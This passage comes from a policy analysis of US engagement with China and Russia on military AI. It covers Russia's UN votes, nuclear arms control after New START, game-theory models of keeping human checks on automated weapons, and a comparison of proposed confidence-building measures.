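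Russia's interests explain its position better than its legal arguments do. A protocol with real prohibitions could restrict the autonomous drones that Russian troops are using in Ukraine, and no Russian official would want to recommend that during the war. A ceasefire would weaken this objection, but Russia would still have the drones and would expect to need them again.

Russia also has no AI company that can compete with the leading American and Chinese ones, and Western export controls have restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. A ban on autonomous drones would still take away something Russia is good at, because these drones need only modest software and cheap parts, which Russia can produce in quantity. The ban would not limit the large models in which Russia is behind, so being the weaker competitor gives it little reason to welcome one.

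In the same month as the Geneva conference, Russia won committee approval at the UN for its own resolution on AI governance, which it sponsored with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future free of dictation by certain countries and corporations. The draft leaves out military uses. Russia is evidently willing to discuss AI at the UN when the subject is Western dominance of the technology and Russian weapons are not on the agenda.

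Russia depends heavily on its nuclear arsenal because its conventional forces are weaker than NATO's and the war in Ukraine has worn them down. It therefore has reason to fear AI that could help the United States track mobile missiles or penetrate Russian command networks. That fear could lead Russia to negotiate, but it could also tempt it to automate more of its own response so that a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. It was designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, and the general in charge of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. According to the usual descriptions, a small crew of officers makes the final decision.

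### Human control and the UN votes

In its papers to the CCW, Russia accepts in principle that people should control autonomous weapons, but insists that each state should choose how. If Russia made a commitment on those terms, no outsider could show that it had broken it, because Russia alone would decide what the commitment required.

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to say the same. China did so that November in a statement Xi agreed with Biden, but Russia is not known to have made an equivalent statement. Russian leaders have as much reason as Chinese ones to keep the power to launch nuclear weapons away from software and subordinates, so their silence does not show that they want a machine to make that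 decision. They may have seen no benefit in giving Washington a statement it had asked for while the United States was arming Ukraine.

Russia's votes at the UN are easier to establish than its reasons for them.

| Subject of the resolution | Body and date | For, against, abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI and international security | General Assembly, December 2024 | 159, 2, 5 | Against | For |
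| AI in nuclear command systems | General Assembly, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Against |
| Moving to negotiations on autonomous weapons | Disarmament committee, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against |
| Governance of non-military AI | Economic committee, November 2026 | 79, 57, 47 | For, as sponsor | Objected |

The last row uses the UN's figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant reports 42 abstentions.

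Russia's 2024 vote is the strongest evidence that it would not engage. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and invited governments to submit their views, but it imposed no restrictions. Only North Korea joined Russia in opposing it. A government worried only about binding limits could have abstained. The vote suggests that Russia did not want a second UN process on the subject, outside the forum where it has a veto.

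The 2025 vote on nuclear command is weaker evidence about Russia in particular, because Washington also opposed that resolution despite having promised in 2022 to keep humans in control. A vote against a UN text therefore does not prove that a government rejects the idea behind it. Nuclear powers often resist other states' attempts to write rules for their arsenals but may accept a similar rule from one another, so the vote does not rule out a quiet agreement between Washington and Moscow.

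### What remains of US-Russian arms control

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's forces and receive regular data on them. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

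In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters that the offer sounded like a good idea, but Washington never formally accepted it. When the treaty lapsed on February 5, 2026, Trump said he would rather have experts work on a "new, improved, and modernized" one. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said a few days later that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did.

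Putin's offer was not very generous. It would not have restored inspections, and it suited Russia, which had less money than the United States to spend on extra warheads. But it was specific, and Washington could have tested it with little risk, since neither side could have built up far beyond the limits within a year. The offer did not mention AI, but it shows that Russia was prepared to continue some nuclear restraint with the United States on equal terms during the Ukraine war. Russia has not shown the same willingness on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

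On the day New START expired, US European Command announced that the United States and Russia had agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. The announcement did not mention AI, and no US-Russian channel is known to handle the subject.

A 1971 accord on reducing the risk of nuclear war already covers part of the danger. Each government must notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorized incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each must also do so if it detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The accord has no expiry date and applies whatever the cause of the incident, so it would cover an autonomous cyber system disrupting a warning network.

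### Three ways to bring Russia in

Nuclear talks are the most suitable place to discuss military AI risk. The US and Russia both have experienced nuclear negotiators, and Russia cares about the result. But a new treaty could take years or never arrive. Trump wants China included in future nuclear limits, while Russia wants British and French weapons to count. If Washington added AI to that negotiation, progress on AI would have to wait until both disputes were settled.

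A separate and much smaller step would avoid this. The two governments could confirm that their duties under the 1971 agreement apply to incidents caused by AI, or Russia could make its own statement that humans will decide on nuclear use. Washington could not check such a statement, and it has reason to be careful with Russian promises, since the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. But the United States already intends to keep humans in control of its own nuclear weapons, so it would lose little if it exchanged this promise with Russia and Russia broke it. The United States should not reduce its preparations for a Russian accident in return for the promise.

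China may be less useful as an intermediary than its direct talks with Russia on military AI suggest. In Beijing in February 2024, officials from the two countries compared their doctrines, discussed the CCW expert group, and announced that their positions were close and that they would cooperate more. Publicly, the talks produced coordination between diplomats but no common limit on weapons and no procedure for accidents. Even that coordination is limited, since China voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI that Russia opposed and did not join Russia's vote against negotiations in October 2026.

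Those differences show that China does not simply follow Russia, but it may still be unable to change Russia's position. Putin would probably resent an American rule passed on by China. China also has little reason to press a partner over a matter that worries Americans more than it worries China, and it would want something in return for doing so. American officials can usefully ask their Chinese counterparts what Russia has said about nuclear command, but they should not give China concessions in exchange for a promise to secure Russia's cooperation.

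The remaining option is for the United States and China to settle a norm first and let Russia adopt it later. Russia could not then delay the start, as it did in Geneva. The precedent is discouraging, however, because Russia has had two years to match the US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons and is not known to have done so. Moscow tends to object to rules it did not help write. It might be more willing to adopt the norm if it could issue the same words as its own policy, without signing an American or Chinese document.

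Washington can make this easier while giving up almost nothing. Russia can join a norm that applies to "nuclear-armed states" but not one written into the US-China trade mechanism, where the AI dialogue now sits. American diplomats could also give Moscow the text before publishing it, which would let Russia comment without giving it a veto.

Of the three, the small nuclear step should be tried first, because Russia has its own interest in it and a legal basis already exists. The United States can pursue a norm with China at the same time and leave it open for others to join. If Russia refused even to confirm a duty it has had since 1971, or demanded concessions on Ukraine for doing so, American officials would have good reason to expect little from it on AI.

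### Whether a two-sided arrangement is worth having

An agreement with China alone would still reduce some of the most serious risks. If a Chinese and an American drone collided near Taiwan, the two governments would need to explain themselves to each other, and Russia's absence would make no difference. Since such measures require neither side to give up a weapon, Russia would gain no military advantage by staying out.

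Russia's absence would matter more for limits on weapons. If Washington and Beijing gave up some class of autonomous weapon, Russia could go on developing it, and the United States would have to consider a war in Europe as well as one in the Pacific. China would have less cause for concern, because it does not plan to fight Russia. The limit would therefore put the United States at a greater disadvantage than China. Unless Russia joined, Washington would need a right to withdraw or an exception for Europe, and Beijing could reasonably call either a loophole.

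Cyber incidents fall somewhere in between. If an autonomous program of unknown origin interfered with an American nuclear command network, as in Sisson's example, a call to Beijing might help US officers judge whether China was responsible, provided they believed the answer. They would learn nothing from it about whether Russia was responsible, though Russia has a larger nuclear arsenal than China and would be an obvious suspect. They would have to ask Moscow separately, using arrangements that Washington and Moscow made long before AI was a concern.

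## Choosing what to ask for

A US official choosing among measures on military AI can ask how confident Washington needs to be that the other side will keep its word, and what the other side gains from the measure even if it does. A joint definition of human control needs almost no trust and gives away very little. Joint work on testing AI also needs little trust, because neither side gives up a weapon, but it could make a rival's weapons more reliable.

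### How much trust a measure needs

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express "how much trust" as a number. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to automate a particular military action, such as firing on an approaching drone, or require a person to approve it. Human approval prevents some accidents but takes time. The numbers show how good each outcome is for Washington, and Beijing's follow the same pattern.

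| | China keeps the check | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps the check | 4 | 1 |
| US automates | 3 | 2 |

If both keep the check, they have fewer accidents and neither has to fear the other's speed, so each gets 4. If both automate, they have more accidents and neither is faster, so each gets 2. If only one automates, it gets 3, because its speed partly makes up for the accidents, and its slower rival gets 1.

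Let p be the probability that China keeps the check. If the United States keeps it too, its average payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. If the United States automates, its average payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping the check is at least as good for the United States when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when China is at least 50% likely to keep it.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither government wants to cheat a partner it expects to cooperate, so only doubt about the other can keep them from cooperating. If each government saw only a 40% chance that the other would keep the check, both would automate and get 2, although both would have preferred 4. How confident each government must be also depends on how much the slower side stands to lose. If keeping the check alone were worth −2 instead of 1, perhaps because the slower side could lose a warship, Washington would need to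 be 80% sure that China would keep it too.

If the payoff for automating alone rises from 3 to 5, keeping the check is still worth 1 + 3p on average, but automating is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Automating is therefore better by 1, whatever the value of p. Even a government certain that its rival would keep the check should drop its own, so both automate and each gets 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it in a single round.

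Repeated dealing can make restraint worthwhile, because a government that cheats today may lose by it later. Suppose each state keeps the check until the other drops it, and then automates permanently. Cheating gains 1 in the current round (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Let w be the weight a government gives to next round's payoff compared with this round's. The later losses are then worth 2w + 2w² + 2w³ + ... = 2w/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if that total is at least 1, which requires w to be at least one third.

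The weight reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. A government that cared about next year as much as this one, but saw only a 30% chance that the arrangement would last that long, would have a weight of 0.3 and would cheat. Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If a cheater could gain for two rounds before its rival reacted, the required weight would rise to about 0.58. Even a high enough weight does not guarantee restraint, because two governments that each expect the other to automate every year will both do so.

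### Real measures and the two games

Some restraints need no trust because a state would choose them anyway. In the assurance game, keeping the check would be one of these if keeping it alone were worth 3 instead of 1, since it would then be the better choice whatever China did. Human control over nuclear launch looks like such a restraint for the United States. CNAS points out that a state that wants strict control for its own reasons can adopt it without first verifying a rival's behavior.

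Russia may see the same pledge differently because of its Perimeter system. CNAS warns that giving up automated retaliation might tempt a frightened state to strike first, or launch on a false alarm, before it lost the ability to respond. The trust a measure needs therefore has to be worked out separately for each country.

Rules for encounters between drones are closer to the assurance game. CNAS compares them to driving on the right, which benefits each driver as long as the others do it too. If every state programmed its autonomous ships and aircraft to fire only when fired upon, none would gain much in peacetime by breaking the rule. Some laws of war work similarly, such as the rule against refusing surrender, because an army that breaks it gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

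Submarine warfare in World War I was a prisoner's dilemma. The older law of naval warfare required attackers to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew. To comply, a submarine had to surface, where its target or an escort could attack it. The rule remained law, but submarines sank ships without warning. In Ukraine, drones that steer themselves to a target present a similar temptation, because an army that insists on a human pilot until impact will lose more drones to jamming. A promise to keep a person in control of the final approach would be very hard to sustain during a war.

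The same technology can therefore create different games in peace and war. When two aircraft shadow each other over the South China Sea, neither government gains much from firing half a second sooner, and both could lose a great deal from an accident. In a battle, half a second might decide which aircraft survives. War may also leave no future cooperation worth protecting, which fits CNAS's observation that restraint on new weapons often collapsed in wartime even when both sides had wanted it. This is a good reason to ask first for rules that apply only in peacetime.

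### Why governments may disagree about the game

Nobody can observe the payoffs, because they are each government's own judgment of what a lead in military AI is worth. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" as a sign of how fierce the competition has become. Taken literally, the remark implies a payoff of 5 or more for automating alone. But Trump was talking about AI in general, so his remark is weak evidence of how the Pentagon values any particular human check.

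China has said publicly that it fears the United States will try to exploit a lead in AI. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for its defense ministry, objected to countries using their advantage in AI to seek "absolute military dominance," according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He was responding to reports that the US military had used AI in Venezuela and Iran. The statement was also propaganda, and Beijing would have reason to make it whether or not it had that fear.

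If Beijing did believe it, China could automate even though it would have preferred mutual restraint. A state that values automating alone at 5 will automate in a single round. Suppose China values it at only 3 but sees a 60% chance that the United States values it at 5. China would then see at most a 40% chance that Washington will keep the check, below the 50% it needs, so it would automate. American officials would see an aggressive rival. Washington could make the same mistake about Beijing.

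Military habits make this more likely. In *Great powers must talk to each other about AI*, Imbrie and Kania of Georgetown's CSET note that militaries tend to assume the worst about one another. A planner who does this will nearly always put the rival's chance of restraint below 50%. Partly for this reason, Imbrie and Kania wanted the United States to add AI safety to its existing talks with China and Russia on cyber security and nuclear stability.

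If US officials believe Beijing is playing an assurance game, they should look for ways to reassure it. If they believe the game is a prisoner's dilemma, they should insist on repeated contact, quick detection of cheating and penalties for it. If they don't know, they should prefer measures worth having in either game.

### What safety help gives away

Even an honest partner may use what it learns from cooperation to build a better weapon. In their 2019 brief, Imbrie and Kania warned that collaboration on safety could make machine learning more reliable and so let rivals field military AI "more quickly and effectively." They still favored selective engagement because the same collaboration could reduce accidents and miscalculation.

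Their brief leaves open how much each country lets safety concerns delay a weapon, which largely determines the value of helping. If China would deploy an unreliable targeting system anyway, advice on testing might prevent an accident without speeding up deployment. But if its generals were holding the system back because they did not trust it, the same advice would remove their reason for waiting. A safer system can also cause more accidents in total. If help halved a drone's failure rate but led a rival to field three times as many, total failures would rise by half.

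CNAS sees this problem in nearly every measure that involves testing, and suggests sharing the outline of a testing process without the technical details. That reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an outline useful enough to prevent accidents would probably also help a competent military engineer.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) favors nontechnical exchange for the same reason. Technical work can be hard to confine to safety. Developers can train a model on human ratings to instill American values or the Chinese Communist Party's. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train the model to attack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

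Nontechnical subjects include procedures for managing risk, definitions of dangerous behavior, and incident reporting. RAND wrote in January 2025 that Washington could learn something here too, because China's AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting. Those rules cover civilian systems, so they might help the United States design a reporting form but would reveal little about the Chinese army.

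RAND also considers the objection that China's capable researchers will discover most American techniques themselves. It answers that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. This is a reasonable argument for protecting technical methods, but a weaker one for protecting general procedures that American agencies have already published.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether cooperation in four areas could advance AI everywhere, help one rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner an opening for sabotage. They judged verification research and shared protocols less challenging than the other two areas.

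| Area | What rivals would work on | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware | Inspectors learn about equipment and security; a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Written procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents | A government shapes the standard to favor itself |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger AI or inserts a back door |
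| Evaluations | Methods for testing what a system can do | Test techniques improve a rival's system or reveal sensitive knowledge |

The reasoning behind this division is more useful than the labels. Writing a protocol mostly means recording what both sides already know. Verification, in this usage, confirms or refutes an existing claim, whereas evaluation is meant to discover something new. Evaluators often try to get a model's best performance, and their techniques can be carried over into its normal use. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, began as a way to improve answers, and some developers later built it into their products.

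RAND would avoid technical cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues regard as fairly manageable, but both can be right if the two governments limit verification research to claims they can check without exposing a working weapon. For instance, they could use an invented system to study how to prove that a log of human approvals is genuine. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Their study concerns technical AI safety in general, and the risks would be greater for military systems.

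### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s, the United States helped its Cold War rival, the Soviet Union, make its nuclear weapons safer by sharing basic ideas for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorized detonation. Washington had good reason to want these locks on Soviet weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

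The United States treated countries differently. RAND reports that American policymakers decided against giving Pakistan the technology because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. RAND also finds that Washington and Moscow had a history of contact between experts, while a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan.

Military AI makes the precedent harder to follow. A lock can be explained without explaining the bomb, and it doesn't make the explosion larger or the missile more accurate. But an AI targeting system's effectiveness depends largely on its reliability. The closest equivalents to a lock are therefore features that limit when a system can act, such as a secure way to confirm a human order or to shut down a drone. Washington could discuss the general idea of such features with less risk than it could discuss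 methods for recognizing targets. It should still consider whether better control would lead China or Russia to deploy weapons they now keep in storage.

### The measures on offer

The 2021 CNAS list of measures is still the most complete. Its broad measures are public norms, expert dialogues, direct talks between militaries, and a code of conduct. But governments could argue for years over the wording of a code or start rival negotiations elsewhere, as they have on cyber operations. A side that cut back its programs to comply would also be vulnerable if another side cheated.

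To reduce accidents, CNAS suggests that governments publicly stress the importance of testing, describe their testing procedures, agree on testing standards, or share civilian safety research. For encounters between forces, it proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Other states could watch how a drone behaved even though they could not read its code. Such agreements have a mixed record, since US and Chinese ships and aircraft continued to have incidents after the two militaries adopted rules for encounters in 2014. The idea has drawn some interest in China, where Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the army, called in 2020 for confidence-building measures that included military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as a model.

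Two of the CNAS proposals are harder to recommend. The first is for militaries to mark their vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. These markings would be easy to fake, many vehicles can switch between modes, and a misunderstood signal could be more dangerous than none. The second is for governments to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are usually those that two governments claim, and each would worry that keeping its systems out weakened its claim.

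CNAS proposes that humans control nuclear launches and that states ban nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed bombers, submarines and other vehicles meant to return. As of 2021, CNAS knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed vehicle of this kind, so the ban would be easier to accept than giving up an existing weapon. It would not cover one-way weapons such as missiles and torpedoes, so it would probably exclude Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia has been developing.

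Sisson and Jiang separately made more recent proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026. Reuters reported that month that neither government had publicly endorsed their ideas. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. A president could still order such an attack under her rule.

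Jiang proposes a longer list. He would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking a nuclear command system. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control," and a military hotline for AI incidents. His interest in civilian infrastructure is partly explained by *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, where he called earlier in the year for research into how weaknesses in private companies' networks could spread to nuclear facilities. American officials would be skeptical of the infrastructure protections because they have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in US infrastructure to prepare for a conflict, an accusation Beijing denies.

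The two experts agree most clearly that software should not start an attack on nuclear command. This is the most promising part of their proposals because it addresses a danger to both countries and lets each keep its cyber weapons. But a government that had to wait for human approval might respond more slowly in a cyber conflict, and its rival could secretly break the rule.

The same Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue had already produced a more detailed American list. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* sets out Sisson's method for deciding which AI crises to address first. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, replied with eight measures. For example, the two militaries could agree on categories of AI failure, exchange testing procedures without sharing code, and notify each other of exercises that involve drone swarms. They could also agree on ways to confirm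 that an official message is genuine, since AI can now imitate a voice.

Kahl would go further than Sisson or Jiang and have both governments promise not to use AI to interfere with nuclear command at all. That would give up an option American commanders might want in a war, and a breach might leave no evidence of who did it. His proposal for routine encounters is easier to accept. During peacetime intercepts and shadowing at sea, a person would have to authorize any use of weapons, including by AI systems. This rule would also give a precise meaning to part of what Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed to in Shenzhen.

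No one has measured how much trust these measures need or how much they give away, so the ratings below are judgments from Washington's point of view.

| Measure | Proposed by | Trust needed | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of human control | Jiang | Low: no force has to change | Low: some official thinking |
| Human control of nuclear launch | CNAS, Jiang | Low: the US wants this anyway | Low |
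| Human approval for weapons use in peacetime encounters | Kahl | Low to medium: little to gain by cheating | Low |
| Human authority over AI cyberattacks on nuclear command | Sisson, Jiang | Medium: cheating is hard to see | Low |
| No use of AI against nuclear command | Kahl | High: gives up a wartime option | Low |
| Protection for energy, finance and healthcare | Jiang | High: intruders can hide for years | Low to medium: could identify critical systems |
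| Rules for encounters between drones | CNAS | Medium: others can see behavior | Medium: a rival learns how drones will react |
| Markings that show autonomy | CNAS | High: easy to fake | Medium: shows which systems act alone |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | CNAS | Medium: others can see some violations | Low to medium: may weaken a territorial claim |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines | CNAS | Medium: a rival could prepare in secret | Low |
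| Notice of exercises with AI systems | Kahl | Low | Medium: helps a rival know when to watch |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Jiang | Low to set up, higher if officers rely on the answer | Low to medium: reveals some failures |
| Exchange of testing procedures | CNAS, Kahl | Low | Medium: may improve a rival's weapons |
| Shared civilian research on AI safety | CNAS | Low | Medium to high: depends on the subject |

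A government can reduce the trust a measure needs by demanding inspections or data, but then both sides have to reveal more. Kahl thinks this is particularly difficult with AI because the same software can serve civilian and military purposes, and a drone that uses it may look identical to one that doesn't. Enough openness to prove compliance could create fears of espionage, which limits how far Washington can go with measures in the "high" trust rows.

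The definition of human control is the best place to begin. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that the lack of an agreed definition holds back rules on AI and nuclear weapons. Experts have already done some of the work. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American half of a pair of glossaries intended to show exactly what each side meant. Separate glossaries are less satisfying than a joint one, but they show where the sides disagree without requiring either to accept the other's wording.

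Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, observes that approval is often only a formality, so a definition should specify what the person does. The governments could begin by agreeing on what information an officer must see before a ship or aircraft fires in a peacetime encounter, and whether the officer can refuse. Washington would first need its own answer. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States develop criteria for exactly how and when humans should be involved in all nuclear-related processes.

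### Starting where AI meets nuclear weapons

Perry World House suggests that agreement may be easier on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Traditional nuclear diplomacy is in poor condition. New START has expired, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Governments are more interested in managing AI, and Perry World House hopes nuclear diplomacy can benefit from that interest. Its new project will look for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

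According to Brookings (2025), participants in its dialogue with Tsinghua agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and Biden and Xi later endorsed the principle in November 2024. This shows that the two sides could move from an unofficial discussion to a statement by their leaders without either revealing how its nuclear forces work. The order of events does not prove that the experts persuaded the presidents, who had their own reasons to agree.

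Perry World House also answers the objection that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to last. It argues that how fast militaries adopt a technology matters more than how fast companies improve it, and that militaries adopt it slowly. The wars in Ukraine and Iran make this doubtful for drones and targeting software. The argument is more convincing for nuclear forces, where a failure could be catastrophic and commanders have good reason to replace equipment cautiously.

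The more serious objection is that the easiest nuclear promise covers the least likely danger. Perry World House acknowledges that governments have found it relatively easy to promise not to let an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself. Even with that promise, a president might order a launch after an AI system wrongly reported an incoming attack. CNAS is particularly concerned about such warning systems, partly because people tend to believe a machine's output.

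The 2024 statement does not address that case. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that the statement covers only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in nuclear command. Bucknall and colleagues overstate what the presidents agreed when they describe the statement as also committing the two countries to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

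A useful next request would be for each government to state that it will not treat an AI-generated warning as proof of an attack unless a separate source confirms it. The United States would have reason to follow that rule whatever China or Russia did, so little trust would be required. The governments could state the principle without describing their sensors. Requests for more detail would quickly become difficult, because information about how a country detects an attack could help an enemy avoid detection.

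### Whether talks pay when the other side is insincere

Some advocates of engagement argue that Washington should talk even to an insincere rival, because it will learn about that government. RAND lists better knowledge of Chinese counterparts among the benefits. Officials can find out who has authority, which terms the two sides understand differently, and which questions make the other delegation stop talking. CNAS adds that private discussions between militaries allow more detailed questions than public statements do and put less pressure on participants to look tough.

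In the assurance game, this knowledge could change Washington's decision. If talks raised its estimate that China would keep a human check from 40% to 60%, Washington would do better to keep its own. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no estimate of China's intentions would change what Washington should do. Talks could still help by revealing which game Chinese officials think they are in, if Washington had some way to test their answers.

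The rival also learns from American questions what worries American officials, and an account of how a US system failed could show it how to cause the same failure again. An insincere delegation could also use the meetings to plant a false belief, which might be worse than leaving US officials ignorant. If American officers wrongly came to believe that Chinese drones would never fire first and relaxed their precautions, they could lose a ship.

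Washington might learn more than Beijing from an honest conversation about procedures, because the Pentagon already publishes more about its AI principles and weapons policies than the Chinese military does. But an insincere Chinese delegation could listen carefully and say almost nothing. American negotiators can limit that disadvantage by exchanging answers one at a time and stopping when the replies become empty.

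The kind of information the two sides learn matters as well as the amount. If each learns how the other would interpret a drone that strayed off course, both are safer and neither gains an advantage in a war. But if one learns how to blind the other's drones, it gains at the other's expense. Xiao Qian, another Chinese participant in the dialogue, recommends that the two countries identify the areas too sensitive for cooperation, avoid continually expanding them, and exchange safety principles and best practices in other areas.

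The knowledge argument therefore justifies talks about definitions, procedures and reactions to accidents, even with a government that may be lying, but it does not justify sharing test results or details of failures in the hope of getting something similar back. Before each session, American officials should decide what they would be willing to say in answer to the questions they plan to ask the Chinese or Russian delegation.

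## Stating shared interests in public

The United States can tell China and Russia which dangers it thinks all three share without meeting them, by publishing a declaration, as it has done several times since 2022. Most of such a declaration is cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make and break without penalty. These statements don't prove sincerity, but they can still be useful.

### What a declaration can do without trust

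A declaration gives governments a text to cite when they criticize one another. On January 3, 2022, Russia and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The declaration did not restrain Russia, which invaded Ukraine seven weeks later and began making nuclear threats. But when the United States, Britain and France criticized those threats that July in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), they could ask Russia to recommit to words it had already accepted. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that lying is easier without shared rules that give others the language for "naming and shaming."

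A declaration may also help officials in Beijing or Moscow who already favor restraint. Carla Freeman, whom Baptista and Chen of Reuters cite, describes a rigid Chinese hierarchy that discourages junior officers from taking the initiative with Americans. It is safer for such an officer to repeat a sentence Xi has approved than to propose a new one. But a declaration offers this protection only after Beijing has adopted its wording. Until then, a Chinese official who quotes it may seem to be arguing the American case. There is little public evidence of how often declarations help or hurt officials in these ways.

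A public promise can make a later reversal politically harder, because Congress, allies and voters can compare a president's conduct with it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, including the United States and China, so a president who openly abandoned human control over it would be making an unpopular choice. But voters might not punish a leader for using a weapon they dislike, and Xi and Putin face no competitive elections. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country needed it, so a president's warnings about the dangers may not build support for restraint.

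Finally, a declaration can attract other states and make a refusal visible. In September 2024 China declined to sign a text on military AI at a summit in Seoul, and Fortune reported it under the headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Such publicity puts pressure only on governments that care how others see them, and the United States faces the same pressure when it refuses to sign.

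### When cheap talk carries information

In the assurance game, each government prefers to keep a human check on some military action only if it expects the other to keep one too. If Washington announces that it will keep the check and Beijing believes it, Beijing does best by keeping its own check, and Washington then does best by following through. An announcement alone can therefore move both governments from the worse outcome, in which neither keeps the check, to the better one, in which both do.

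But the announcement does not show what Washington plans to do. Washington would make the same announcement if it planned to automate, because it would benefit if Beijing kept the check and stayed slower. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this problem in 1990. Talk is more reliable when a lie would hurt the liar. If two navies announce which side their drones will pass on, neither gains by announcing one side and taking the other, because both could lose a drone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the announcement makes no difference, because Beijing should automate whether or not it believes Washington.

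A government that declares shared interests is also warning that some use of AI is dangerous, and it may be tempted to exaggerate. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a speaker. Suppose the true danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only Washington knows it. Beijing wants its caution to match the danger. Washington benefits from a slower China, so it wants Beijing's caution to exceed the danger by an amount b. Each government's loss is the square of the gap between Beijing's actual caution and the level that government prefers.

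Suppose Washington says "low" when the danger is below a cutoff c, and "high" otherwise. Beijing responds to each word with caution equal to the average danger it could refer to, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". When the danger is exactly c, Washington must be indifferent between the two responses, so the level of caution it wants from Beijing, c + b, must be halfway between them. That gives c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, or c = 1/2 − 2b.

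If the two governments want the same thing, b is 0 and the warning divides the range in half. If b is 0.1, Washington says "high" for any danger above 0.3, so Beijing learns less from the warning. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to 0, so Washington would call every danger high and Beijing should ignore the warning.

Nobody can measure b, but it surely varies by subject. The United States gains little if China keeps a person in charge of nuclear launch but could gain a great deal if China slowed its AI development, so Beijing has more reason to believe an American warning about nuclear command than one about advanced AI in general. This makes the nuclear declarations the most favorable test of what public statements can achieve.

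### The nuclear declarations of 2022 to 2024

In their joint July 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon repeated the American promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. The three governments called the pledge long-standing policy, so it is not an example of Washington persuading London and Paris to change course.

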